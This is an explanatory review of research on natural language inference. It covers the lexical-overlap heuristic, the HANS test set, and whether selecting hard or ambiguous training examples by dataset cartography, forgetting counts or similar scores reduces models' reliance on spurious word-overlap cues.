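# Does training on hard or ambiguous examples reduce reliance on spurious heuristics in natural language inference?

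## Natural language inference and the lexical-overlap heuristic

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of labeling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction means the hypothesis cannot be true when the premise is, and neutral means the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Researchers use the task mainly to test language understanding, because a system that did it correctly in general would have to handle word meaning, grammar, negation, quantity and a fair amount of common knowledge.

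Neural models have scored well on standard NLI tests for years, partly because they tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share the same words. One proposed remedy is to train on examples that are hard or ambiguous for a model, in the hope that this shortcut fails on them.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) illustrate the labels with three real pairs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". "okay well i live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton", since the speaker might rent.

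### How the training data came to carry cues

Modern NLI models need hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, and crowd workers wrote most of them. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. The premises were photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

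Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure to build the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI). Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. The 392,702 training pairs come from five of these genres. The test data are split into a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five. Four further workers relabelled each development and test pair, but nobody relabelled the training pairs, which keep the label their writer intended.

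This recipe yields fluent sentences and equal numbers of each label, but people who have to invent many true, possible and false sentences quickly fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured the effect of these habits by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise there is no inference to make, so the classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two halves of MNLI.

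Individual words explain much of this. "Nobody", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment. Clauses giving a purpose or cause were associated with neutral, because adding a reason is an easy way to write something plausible that the premise neither confirms nor rules out. The dog example in the SNLI instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the workers. The problem also extends beyond two corpora. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that a hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

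Word overlap is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a classifier that never sees the premise cannot use it. But the same annotators' haste seems to produce it, because the quickest way to write a sentence that must be true is to delete some words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones, with similar trends in MNLI. Complete overlap is rare in SNLI, but since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis that has it is entailed about 96% of the time.

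Lexical overlap still partly predicts the label in newer datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports a test of a simple rule that labels the pairs with the most overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the least as neutral. The rule reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 57% on the unfiltered data. Filtering lowered this to 54% on the normal set and 40% on a harder one.

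### Three heuristics, one inside the other

A cue in the data is only an opportunity. To find out whether models take it, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, spelled out three rules that a model might pick up from MNLI, each with pairs on which the rule gives the wrong answer:

- The lexical-overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
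- The subsequence heuristic predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Every constituent of the premise is a subsequence of it, and every subsequence overlaps completely with the premise, so a model that follows the lexical-overlap heuristic will make all three kinds of mistake. People also use the name more loosely for a tendency to predict entailment when *most* of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) documents a corresponding bias, in which models treat *low* overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

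A model can settle on the lexical-overlap heuristic because training reduces its average error over the training set, and the heuristic is rarely wrong in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it. A pair whose label goes against a heuristic is called a *counterexample* (or a "minority example" in some papers). In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these pairs by learning a second shortcut, that a dropped negation means contradiction, while still using the overlap heuristic elsewhere.

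Counts of the counterexamples differ, presumably because of different rules for matching words. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found 727 non-entailed MNLI pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. On either count, the counterexamples make up less than 0.2% of the training set.

### HANS and the first BERT result

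Ordinary test data cannot expose the heuristic because the test pairs contain the same patterns as the training pairs. Such data are *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) test data are collected or built independently of the training data. An OOD set may test many kinds of reasoning at once or target a single shortcut.

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a targeted test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built for their study. For each of three heuristics, they wrote five sentence templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. They chose the vocabulary so that nearly any noun is a plausible subject or object for any verb, which means a model cannot reject "The lawyer visited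 the doctors" for sounding odd. Where a pair depends on a particular use of a verb, the verb occurs in that use at least 50 times in MNLI's training set. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

A model that always follows the heuristics therefore gets every entailed pair in HANS right and every non-entailed pair wrong. It scores 50% overall, the same as random guessing, which is one of several reasons to read HANS scores with care.

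The best model in the 2019 study was BERT, a language model from Google that was then close to the state of the art. Researchers *fine-tune* a model like this, which has already learned from a large body of text, by training it further on labelled examples of one task. They usually make several full passes, or *epochs*, over those examples. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the entailed part of HANS, it scored 95%, 99% and 98% for the three heuristics, in the order above, but on the non-entailed part it scored only 16%, 4% and 16%. It got every example wrong when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor").

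Unlike the models, people are about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs. McCoy and colleagues also gave HANS pairs to Mechanical Turk workers, who found them hard but scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the non-entailed ones. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The BERT figures are too old to represent current models. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four, and got 62.5% overall on HANS with the same size of BERT and 77.1% with RoBERTa-large, a larger related model pretrained on about ten times as much text. But plain fine-tuning of BERT still gives results like the old ones. In *UNMASK* (2026), it reaches 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, with 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. The spread across runs for that last figure is about as large as the figure itself. McCoy and colleagues also found wide variation in *BERTs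 of a feather*. Across 100 fine-tuning runs, MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, while accuracy on those same HANS pairs ranged from 5% to 55%.

The evidence for large language models is patchier. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, such models often give the correct answer low probability on non-entailed HANS pairs, as the overlap heuristic would predict. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) still uses HANS as a diagnostic for LLaMA and Qwen models, and its training method improves results mostly on the non-entailed pairs. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deletes all the nouns from the test sentences and finds that GPT-4o keeps 56% of its above-chance MNLI performance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. The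 models must be using something other than full understanding of the sentences, but not necessarily overlap. They might be guessing from the remaining words or remembering a widely available benchmark.

### The proposal, and the two claims inside it

If a scarcity of counterexamples causes the problem, one response is to change the training examples. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to choose them automatically. They fine-tuned a model once and recorded, after each epoch, the probability it gave to each training example's assigned label. The mean of those probabilities is the example's *confidence*, and their standard deviation is its *variability*. An example is hard-to-learn for that model if its probability stays low, and ambiguous if its probability varies widely across epochs. They then trained a new model on a third of the data, taken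 from one of these groups.

Training on hard or ambiguous examples might reduce reliance on lexical overlap because a model that follows the heuristic gets counterexamples wrong, at least for a while. The model should therefore assign low or unsteady probabilities to their correct labels, and selecting examples with such probabilities should raise the share of counterexamples in the training data. Only an inspection of the hard and ambiguous groups can confirm that they contain a larger share of counterexamples.

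Gururangan and colleagues, three of whom later co-wrote *Dataset Cartography*, considered a cruder version in 2018, which was to keep only the training examples that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. They saw two difficulties. First, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which replaces the old cue with a new one. Second, the easy examples also teach true facts, such as that a dog is an animal. Both difficulties could also arise when examples are selected by confidence or variability.

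People who recommend training on hard or ambiguous examples may mean that it raises accuracy on out-of-distribution test sets or that it makes the model rely less on word overlap. *Dataset Cartography* supports the first claim for NLI with results on NLI Diagnostics, a test set sorted by linguistic phenomenon. Those results are only indirect evidence about the second claim, because NLI Diagnostics is not built like HANS, where the word-overlap heuristic gives the wrong label for half the pairs.

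In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) raised much the same worry about related methods that give less weight to examples a deliberately simple model can solve from surface features. They asked whether the resulting OOD gains reflect better language understanding or just a bias in another direction.

OOD accuracy can rise even if a model relies on word overlap as much as before. In an invented OOD test set of 1,000 pairs, 100 have a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. The other 900 have no such overlap and test negation, quantity, world knowledge and so on. A model trained on all of MNLI gets 585 of the 900 and 10 of the 100 right, for an accuracy of 59.5%. A model trained on the ambiguous third gets 630 of the 900 right, perhaps because it has stopped treating every "never" as a contradiction. It still answers "entailment" on 90 of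 the 100 overlap pairs and gets only 10 right, but its overall accuracy is 64%, which is 4.5 points higher.

Training can also reduce a model's reliance on overlap without raising its OOD accuracy. Another model might get 60 of the 100 overlap pairs right, and still recognise overlapping pairs that really are entailed, but drop to 535 correct on the other 900. Its OOD accuracy would again be 59.5%, although it would rely on overlap far less.

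## How confidence and variability sort training examples

For dataset cartography, Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large and followed these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the full training set, for six epochs on SNLI or five on MultiNLI, shuffling the examples before each epoch.
2. After each epoch, record the probability of every training example's assigned label.
3. Compute each example's confidence and variability, and a third score called correctness.
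4. Rank the examples by one score and keep a third of them, such as the third with the highest variability.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on that third alone.

If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities after five epochs, the formulas for confidence (μ) and variability (σ) are:

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

σ² = ((p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + (p₃ − μ)² + (p₄ − μ)² + (p₅ − μ)²) / 5

Correctness is the share of epochs in which the model predicts the assigned label. It is coarse, since five epochs allow only six values.

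Three invented examples show how the scores separate the groups:

| Probability of the assigned label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.015 | 5/5 | easy-to-learn |
| 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0/5 | hard-to-learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 3/5 | ambiguous |

In the last row, the probabilities differ from their mean by −0.36, 0.24, −0.26, 0.34 and 0.04. Their squares average 0.0744, and the square root of that is 0.27. The model is wrong in the third epoch because a probability of 0.3 for the correct label leaves 0.7 for the other two, so one of them must have at least 0.35.

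One easy-to-learn pair from SNLI has the premise "A girl sits with excavating tools examining a rock" and the hypothesis "Two men writing a draft of a speech", labeled contradiction. The sentences share no content words, so a model could label the pair correctly whether or not it understood them.

### The shape of the map

Swayamdipta and colleagues plot every example with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical, and call the result a data map. On all four of their datasets, the points form a bell lying on its side. Most examples are in the top left corner (easy-to-learn), a smaller group is at the bottom left (hard-to-learn), and the ambiguous examples are on the right.

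Part of this shape is plain arithmetic. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself, and the average of the squares is therefore at most μ. The variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which gives

σ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The right-hand side is largest at μ = 0.5, where σ can reach 0.5, and falls to zero as μ approaches 0 or 1. Variability can reach 0.3 only if confidence is between 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.4 only if confidence is between 0.2 and 0.8. Highly variable examples must therefore have middling confidence. The reverse is not true, since an example that stays at 0.5 in every epoch has middling confidence but no variability.

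Any model's map must fit inside this boundary, so a bell shape is weak evidence that a dataset contains three distinct kinds of example. Much weaker models, including a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, also produced bell-shaped maps of SNLI, though with blurrier regions.

The usual selection rule makes the hard-to-learn and ambiguous groups overlap heavily, although their names suggest separate sets. Under this rule, as stated in *FTFT* (Du, Gatt and Nguyen, 2023), an example is ambiguous if its variability is in the top 33%, hard-to-learn if its confidence is in the bottom 33%, and easy if neither holds. Hard-to-learn examples don't need to have low variability, so an example can be in both groups.

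The hard and ambiguous groups mostly contain the same examples. For RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, Du and colleagues found that 64.2% of the training examples were easy, which leaves 35.8% that were hard, ambiguous or both. Each group was 33% of the data, so they must have shared about 30%, or roughly nine-tenths of each group. The same calculation gives an overlap of 84% to 91% for four other reasonably strong models. Swayamdipta and colleagues used the same model, dataset and 33% cut, so when they compared training on hard examples with training on ambiguous ones, the two training sets were probably very similar.

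The 33% cut is a choice, because there is no natural boundary in the scores between easy and ambiguous examples. For RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, 86% of examples count as easy with a 10% cut and 47% with a 50% cut. In *How Hard is this Test Set?*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2024) avoid a fixed percentage by fitting a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. About three-quarters of MultiNLI's validation pairs fall in their easy cluster. But they still had to choose the number of clusters, and they named the clusters by average confidence, so their "ambiguous" means middling confidence rather than high variability.

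### What the scores depend on

An example's score depends on the model and the training run as well as the example itself. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that similar models produce similar-looking maps but may place the same example in different regions.

How an example is classified also depends on how long the model trains. Suppose a model gives an example's label a probability of 0.1 after each of the first three epochs and 0.9 after each later one. After three epochs, the example has a confidence of 0.1 and no variability, so it looks hard-to-learn. After five, its confidence is 0.42 and its variability is 0.39, which makes it strongly ambiguous. After twenty, its confidence is 0.78 and its variability is 0.29, which puts it closer to easy-to-learn. Rankings may be more stable in practice. On WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of commonsense reasoning, Swayamdipta and colleagues found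 that variability from a run they stopped early correlated well with variability from a complete run.

Neither confidence nor variability depends on the order of the probabilities. The sequences 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 have the same scores, although the model forgot the first example twice and learned the second. *SOI Matters* (Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2025) separates such cases by sorting examples into six patterns over ten epochs: never learned, always correct, forgotten once, forgotten at least twice, learned early and learned late. On its map for a Persian intent classification task, the late-learned examples were spread over the hard and ambiguous regions. The forgotten ones appeared in all three regions, most densely in the ambiguous one. The map differs slightly from the standard one because it averages the model's highest probability, whichever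 label that belongs to. Still, it suggests that the ambiguous group mixes examples a model learns slowly with examples it repeatedly forgets.

An example's confidence and variability also depend partly on chance, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. The *seed* is the number that fixes these choices. Across five seeds on WinoGrande, the average correlation between runs was 0.75 or higher for both measures. Swayamdipta and colleagues call this fairly stable, but at a correlation of 0.75, one run's scores account for only 56% of the variance in another's. They do not report this correlation for SNLI or MultiNLI.

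When difficulty scores are used to select examples, what matters most is how many examples change groups between training runs. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, by training the same image classifier 40 times. They averaged difficulty scores over five runs, split the examples into an easier and a harder half, and repeated this with five other runs. The two splits disagreed on 5% to 20% of the examples, depending on which difficulty score was used. Scores also varied more between runs for the harder examples, which are the ones selection is meant to find. Dataset cartography normally uses a single run, so its groups could be even less stable, though results on photographs may not carry over to sentence pairs.

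Finally, the scores measure agreement with the *assigned* label, which may be wrong. Suppose the hard-to-learn example in the table is mislabelled, and the model gives all the remaining probability to the correct label. If the label were corrected, the same predictions would give it probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Confidence would rise from 0.06 to 0.94, variability would stay at 0.014, and the example would be classed as easy to learn. A low confidence score therefore cannot distinguish a difficult pair from a mislabelled one.

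### Other ways to score difficulty

Researchers have proposed many other difficulty scores, which differ in what they measure and how much computing they need.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count **forgetting events**, in which a model goes from classifying an example correctly to classifying it wrongly. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so they check each example only when it comes up in training, which gives a lower bound on the true count. When ranking examples, they treat those the model never learns as forgotten infinitely many times. In the table above, the easy example has no forgetting events, the ambiguous one has one (between the second and third epochs), and the hard one is treated as having infinitely many. The counts were fairly consistent in their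 image experiments, with an average correlation of 89.2% between seeds.

Forgetting provides a natural cutoff that confidence lacks, because a model either has forgotten an example (or never learned it) or has not. The number of forgettable examples still depends on the model. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) found 17,748 in MultiNLI with BERT, 46,740 with a BiLSTM (an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions) and 63,390 with a bag-of-words model. These sets range from 4.5% of the training data for BERT to 16% for the bag-of-words model. A third of MultiNLI is about 131,000 pairs, so at most 14% of any selection that size can be forgettable for BERT, and the rest must be pairs that BERT learned and did not forget.

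The two small models take little compute to train, and the only thing to store is whether each prediction was right. The bag-of-words model represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors, so "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" have the same representation. It therefore cannot use word order, which counterexamples to the overlap heuristic often depend on.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) use AFLite to remove examples whose labels very simple classifiers can often guess without having trained on them. They fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the data, discard that 10%, and use the model to turn each remaining example into a fixed list of numbers. They then split these examples at random many times, each time training a linear classifier on one part and testing it on the other. An example's *predictability*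 is the share of its tests in which the classifier gets its label right. AFLite removes a batch of the most predictable examples, recomputes the scores on the rest, and repeats.

AFLite reduced SNLI from about 550,000 examples to 182,000. It scores each example using only classifiers that were not trained on it, so an example cannot look easy because it was memorised, as can happen with confidence. The method needs only one fine-tuning run, on a tenth of the data, followed by many rounds of training small classifiers. It separates predictable examples from the rest but does not distinguish hard examples from ambiguous ones.

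**Prediction entropy** measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over all the labels. It is highest when the labels are equally likely and close to zero when one label gets nearly all the probability. It can be computed without labels, in a single pass through a trained model, so it can help to decide which new examples are worth paying people to label. It is less useful for choosing among examples that already have labels, because it doesn't depend on which label is correct. An example gets the same entropy whether the model gives 98% to the right label or 98% to a wrong one. Entropy can therefore identify examples the model is unsure about, but it can't separate easy examples from hard ones that the model confidently gets wrong.

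The simplest approach is to train a model once and collect the examples it misclassifies. Du and colleagues describe a method of this kind called Just Train Twice, which gives those examples more weight when training the final model. It keeps the first model weak because a large network that trains for long enough fits nearly all its training examples and leaves few mistakes to collect. This takes one extra training run, but it records only whether the model got each example right or wrong at one point in training, so the choice of that point matters a great deal.

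Cosma and colleagues use eight measures together. They compute confidence, variability, correctness and the *area under the margin* for an ordinary model and again for one that sees only the hypothesis, which requires two training runs. In each epoch, the margin is the model's raw score for the assigned label minus its highest raw score for any other label, and the area is the average margin over epochs. Raw scores have no upper limit, so the margin can still distinguish examples whose probabilities are all close to 1. The hypothesis-only measures can pick out pairs with a giveaway word such as "never", but not pairs with high lexical overlap.

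These differences may affect how examples are ranked less than they seem to. Kwok and colleagues compared several scores on CIFAR-10, including average loss, accuracy, margin and forgetting events, and found that a single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among them. They did not include the variability of the assigned label's probability, and say it is unclear whether that adds a second dimension. The heavy overlap between hard and ambiguous examples in MultiNLI suggests that variability adds little with a strong model and a 33% cutoff.

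### Borrowing scores from a smaller model

Dataset cartography takes about twice as much compute as plain fine-tuning if the model that computes the scores is as large as the model trained on the selected examples and both train for the same number of steps. Du and colleagues tested whether a model that needs less compute could do the scoring. They scored MultiNLI with seven other models, from TinyBERT (4.4 million parameters) to RoBERTa-large (355 million), and trained DeBERTaV3-large (304 million) on the third that each model's scores ranked most ambiguous. They counted the transfer of scores between models as successful if accuracy on AdversarialNLI, a test set whose writers tried to fool existing models, was about as high as after training on all the data, or higher.

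Five of the seven scoring models passed. On the first of AdversarialNLI's three rounds, DeBERTaV3-large reached 59.0% accuracy using its own scores and 60.1% using those of DeBERTaV3-small, which takes about a seventh as much compute to train. Using the smaller model's scores reduced total compute from 200% of that for plain fine-tuning to 114%, and to about 52% when Du and colleagues also stopped the final training early. The ambiguous examples selected with the small and large versions of DeBERTaV3 overlapped nearly as much as those from two runs of the same version with different seeds. The experiment shows that gains in OOD accuracy can persist when the scoring model changes. It does not show whether any effect on the heuristic also persists, because AdversarialNLI does not isolate lexical overlap.

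Selecting training examples with scores from the two weakest models reduced accuracy on the same round. Accuracy was 50.7% with ELECTRA-small's scores and 42.5% with TinyBERT's, compared with 59.9% after training on all examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI itself stayed above 89%, so the drop would have been hard to detect with ordinary validation data.

Du and colleagues traced the failure to a difference in which examples have high variability for weak and strong models. TinyBERT learns the easier examples so slowly that their probabilities keep climbing from epoch to epoch, which gives them high variability. The probabilities of the hardest examples stay close to zero, so their variability is low. TinyBERT's "ambiguous" third therefore contains many easy examples. A stronger model has already learned the easier examples after one epoch, and the probabilities of the hard ones climb instead. Checking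 the overlap between the hard and ambiguous groups reveals the problem before the larger model is trained. By the calculation used above, only about 13% of TinyBERT's hard examples are also ambiguous, against about 90% of RoBERTa-large's.

A weak model can still select useful examples if a different score is used. The bag-of-words model of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues was less accurate on MultiNLI than TinyBERT (64% against 67%), yet a second round of fine-tuning on its forgettable examples worked at least as well as one on BERT's own. This is probably because forgettable examples include those a model never learns. The set therefore contains the difficult pairs that a weak model gets wrong in every epoch, which a ranking by variability would leave out.

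## Where counterexamples to the heuristic fall among hard and ambiguous examples

Training on hard or ambiguous examples should weaken the lexical-overlap heuristic only if counterexamples are more common among them than in the full training set. The main reason to expect this is that a model learns the word-overlap cue early, because it is simple, and fits the exceptions only with further training.

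Suppose the premise "The manager thanked the clerk" is paired with the hypothesis "The clerk thanked the manager" and labelled neutral, and the model gives that label probabilities of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.95 over six epochs. After three epochs, the pair has a confidence of 0.08 and a variability of 0.03, so it is hard-to-learn. After six, its confidence is 0.43 and its variability is 0.37, so it is ambiguous.

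Some counterexamples may be neither hard nor ambiguous. A model could fit about half of those that McCoy and colleagues counted, perhaps within an epoch, by treating a dropped negation as a contradiction. These pairs would then look easy-to-learn, and selecting hard or ambiguous examples would discard them. Losing them might matter little, because a model can fit them without using word order.

### How late models learn counterexamples

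Tu and colleagues measured the delay in learning counterexamples by fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI for 20 epochs. They defined counterexamples as non-entailed pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The training loss on these pairs fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. On held-out data, accuracy levelled off around epoch 10 for counterexamples and around epoch 5 for all pairs. Accuracy on HANS also kept rising until about epoch 10.

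A model can reduce its training loss by memorising individual pairs. But accuracy also rose on held-out counterexamples, so the model must have learned something that carries over to new pairs. After epoch 10, training loss kept falling but held-out accuracy stopped rising, which looks more like memorisation.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a similar end state in image classifiers trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. By the end of training, loss no longer separated the typical photographs from the exceptions. But when Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to the inputs, the classifier changed its predictions far more often on the exceptions. Kumar attributes this to the model classifying the typical photographs by a shared rule and fitting each exception individually. If the same happens in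 NLI, a late rise in a counterexample's probability doesn't show that the model has learned to use word order.

Dataset cartography records only five epochs of training on MultiNLI, and BERT's loss on counterexamples is still falling at that point, so counterexamples could plausibly fall in the hard and ambiguous groups. However, Tu and colleagues' loss curves are for BERT, whereas Swayamdipta and colleagues drew their maps with RoBERTa-large, which may learn counterexamples sooner. The BERT curves are also averages, so a slow decline could hide a mixture of pairs the model learns immediately and pairs it hardly learns at all.

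Counterexamples also differ widely in difficulty. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on HANS pairs and on the same number of pairs from PAWS, a set of questions that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and was only about 90% even with all 11,990 training pairs. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. A short counterexample with a simple swap might therefore become ambiguous within five epochs, while a long one stays hard-to-learn.

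Models need the counterexamples to do well on HANS. Tu and colleagues sorted MultiNLI's non-entailed pairs by the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, then removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell significantly for every model. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of examples at random, as a control, left accuracy unchanged.

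The control is imperfect because random removal also takes out entailed pairs. But removing 6.4% of the data, all from non-entailed pairs, raises the entailed share only from about 33% to 36%, which seems too little to explain a fall to chance accuracy. That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. Accuracy kept falling as more pairs were removed, so models seem to learn from pairs with high but incomplete overlap too.

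### The make-up of forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues provide more direct evidence about where counterexamples fall. They measured the word overlap of forgettable examples with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. They also counted how often the hypothesis contains one of six words associated with contradiction: "not", "no", "doesn't", "don't", "never" and "any".

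| MultiNLI training pairs | Average overlap, entailed | Average overlap, not entailed | Contradictions with one of the six words | Other pairs with one of the six words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 0.22 | 31.5% | 10.4% |
| Forgettable for the bag-of-words model | 0.26 | 0.30 | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Forgettable for the BiLSTM | 0.25 | 0.28 | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Forgettable for BERT | 0.26 | 0.26 | 14.2% | 12.3% |

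In the full training set, entailed pairs share more words than other pairs, and contradictions are three times as likely to contain one of the six words. Both associations shrink, disappear or reverse among forgettable examples. The selection procedure doesn't use either cue, only whether each prediction was right. Overlap shows much the same pattern in a set of paraphrased questions (0.51 against 0.34 in the full data, and 0.50 for both among BERT's forgettable examples). The gap in overlap changes less in a fact-checking dataset, where it was only 0.19 against 0.15 in the full data.

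The two weaker models produce the larger reversal in overlap, probably because they rely on overlap more. If a model often predicts entailment when overlap is high, its mistakes will include many non-entailed pairs with high overlap and many entailed pairs with low overlap.

Only the first of those two kinds of mistake involves counterexamples to the lexical-overlap heuristic. An entailed pair that shares few words teaches the model that low overlap doesn't rule out entailment, which is not what HANS tests. For BERT, the gap in average overlap between entailed pairs and the others closes from 0.11 to zero, because overlap falls by 0.07 among the entailed pairs and rises by 0.04 among the others. Forgettable examples contain more counterexamples than a random sample, as Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude, but the change in the gap overstates how many more.

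The Jaccard index can also be low for counterexamples with complete overlap. If a hypothesis uses five of a premise's 20 distinct words and no others, the overlap is complete, but the index is only 5/20, or 0.25. Such a pair would barely change the average for non-entailed pairs. Counting how many of the 727 pairs are in each forgettable set would be more informative than these averages.

Scores that track a model's errors also find counterexamples to other shortcuts, though a score that counts only forgetting does so less reliably. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) ranked training examples by three such scores and checked how well each ranking put counterexamples first on five datasets, four of images and one of online comments. The size of the error in the predicted probabilities and prediction entropy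 both did substantially better than chance on all five.

The third score, the number of forgetting events, gave uneven results. Its average precision, which is higher when counterexamples come nearer the top of the ranking, was 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random ordering, but only 35.9% against 30.4% on another image dataset. One likely reason is that an example the model never learns has no forgetting events, so a plain count can rank the counterexamples that are hardest to learn last. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues include never-learned examples in their selection.

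### Single-word cues in the ambiguous group

For ambiguous examples, the usual evidence comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should reveal the label by itself, because meaning depends on how words combine. In SNLI, each of the three labels should therefore accompany a given word a third of the time. They test for departures from this with

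z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs and p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a particular label. If a word occurs 900 times, 400 of them in contradictions, p̂ is 0.444 and z is 7.1. With 40 contradictions out of 90 occurrences, p̂ is the same but z is only 2.2. Gardner and colleagues test about 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold, which works out at a z of about 5. Only the more frequent word passes it.

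Smaller samples produce fewer detections, so a fair comparison needs two samples of the same size. Gardner and colleagues took the ambiguous examples from an SNLI data map, discarded some to balance the labels, and drew a random sample of equal size from the whole training set. The ambiguous examples had far fewer words above the threshold than the random sample. The difference appeared in common words that occurred slightly more often with one label, as well as in extreme cases such as "nobody".

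This shows that individual words are less strongly associated with labels in ambiguous examples, but it does not test lexical overlap. "Thanked", "manager" and "clerk" could each be equally common under all three labels even if pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise were still nearly always entailed. Gardner and colleagues also describe this part of their paper as not rigorous and meant only as a starting point.

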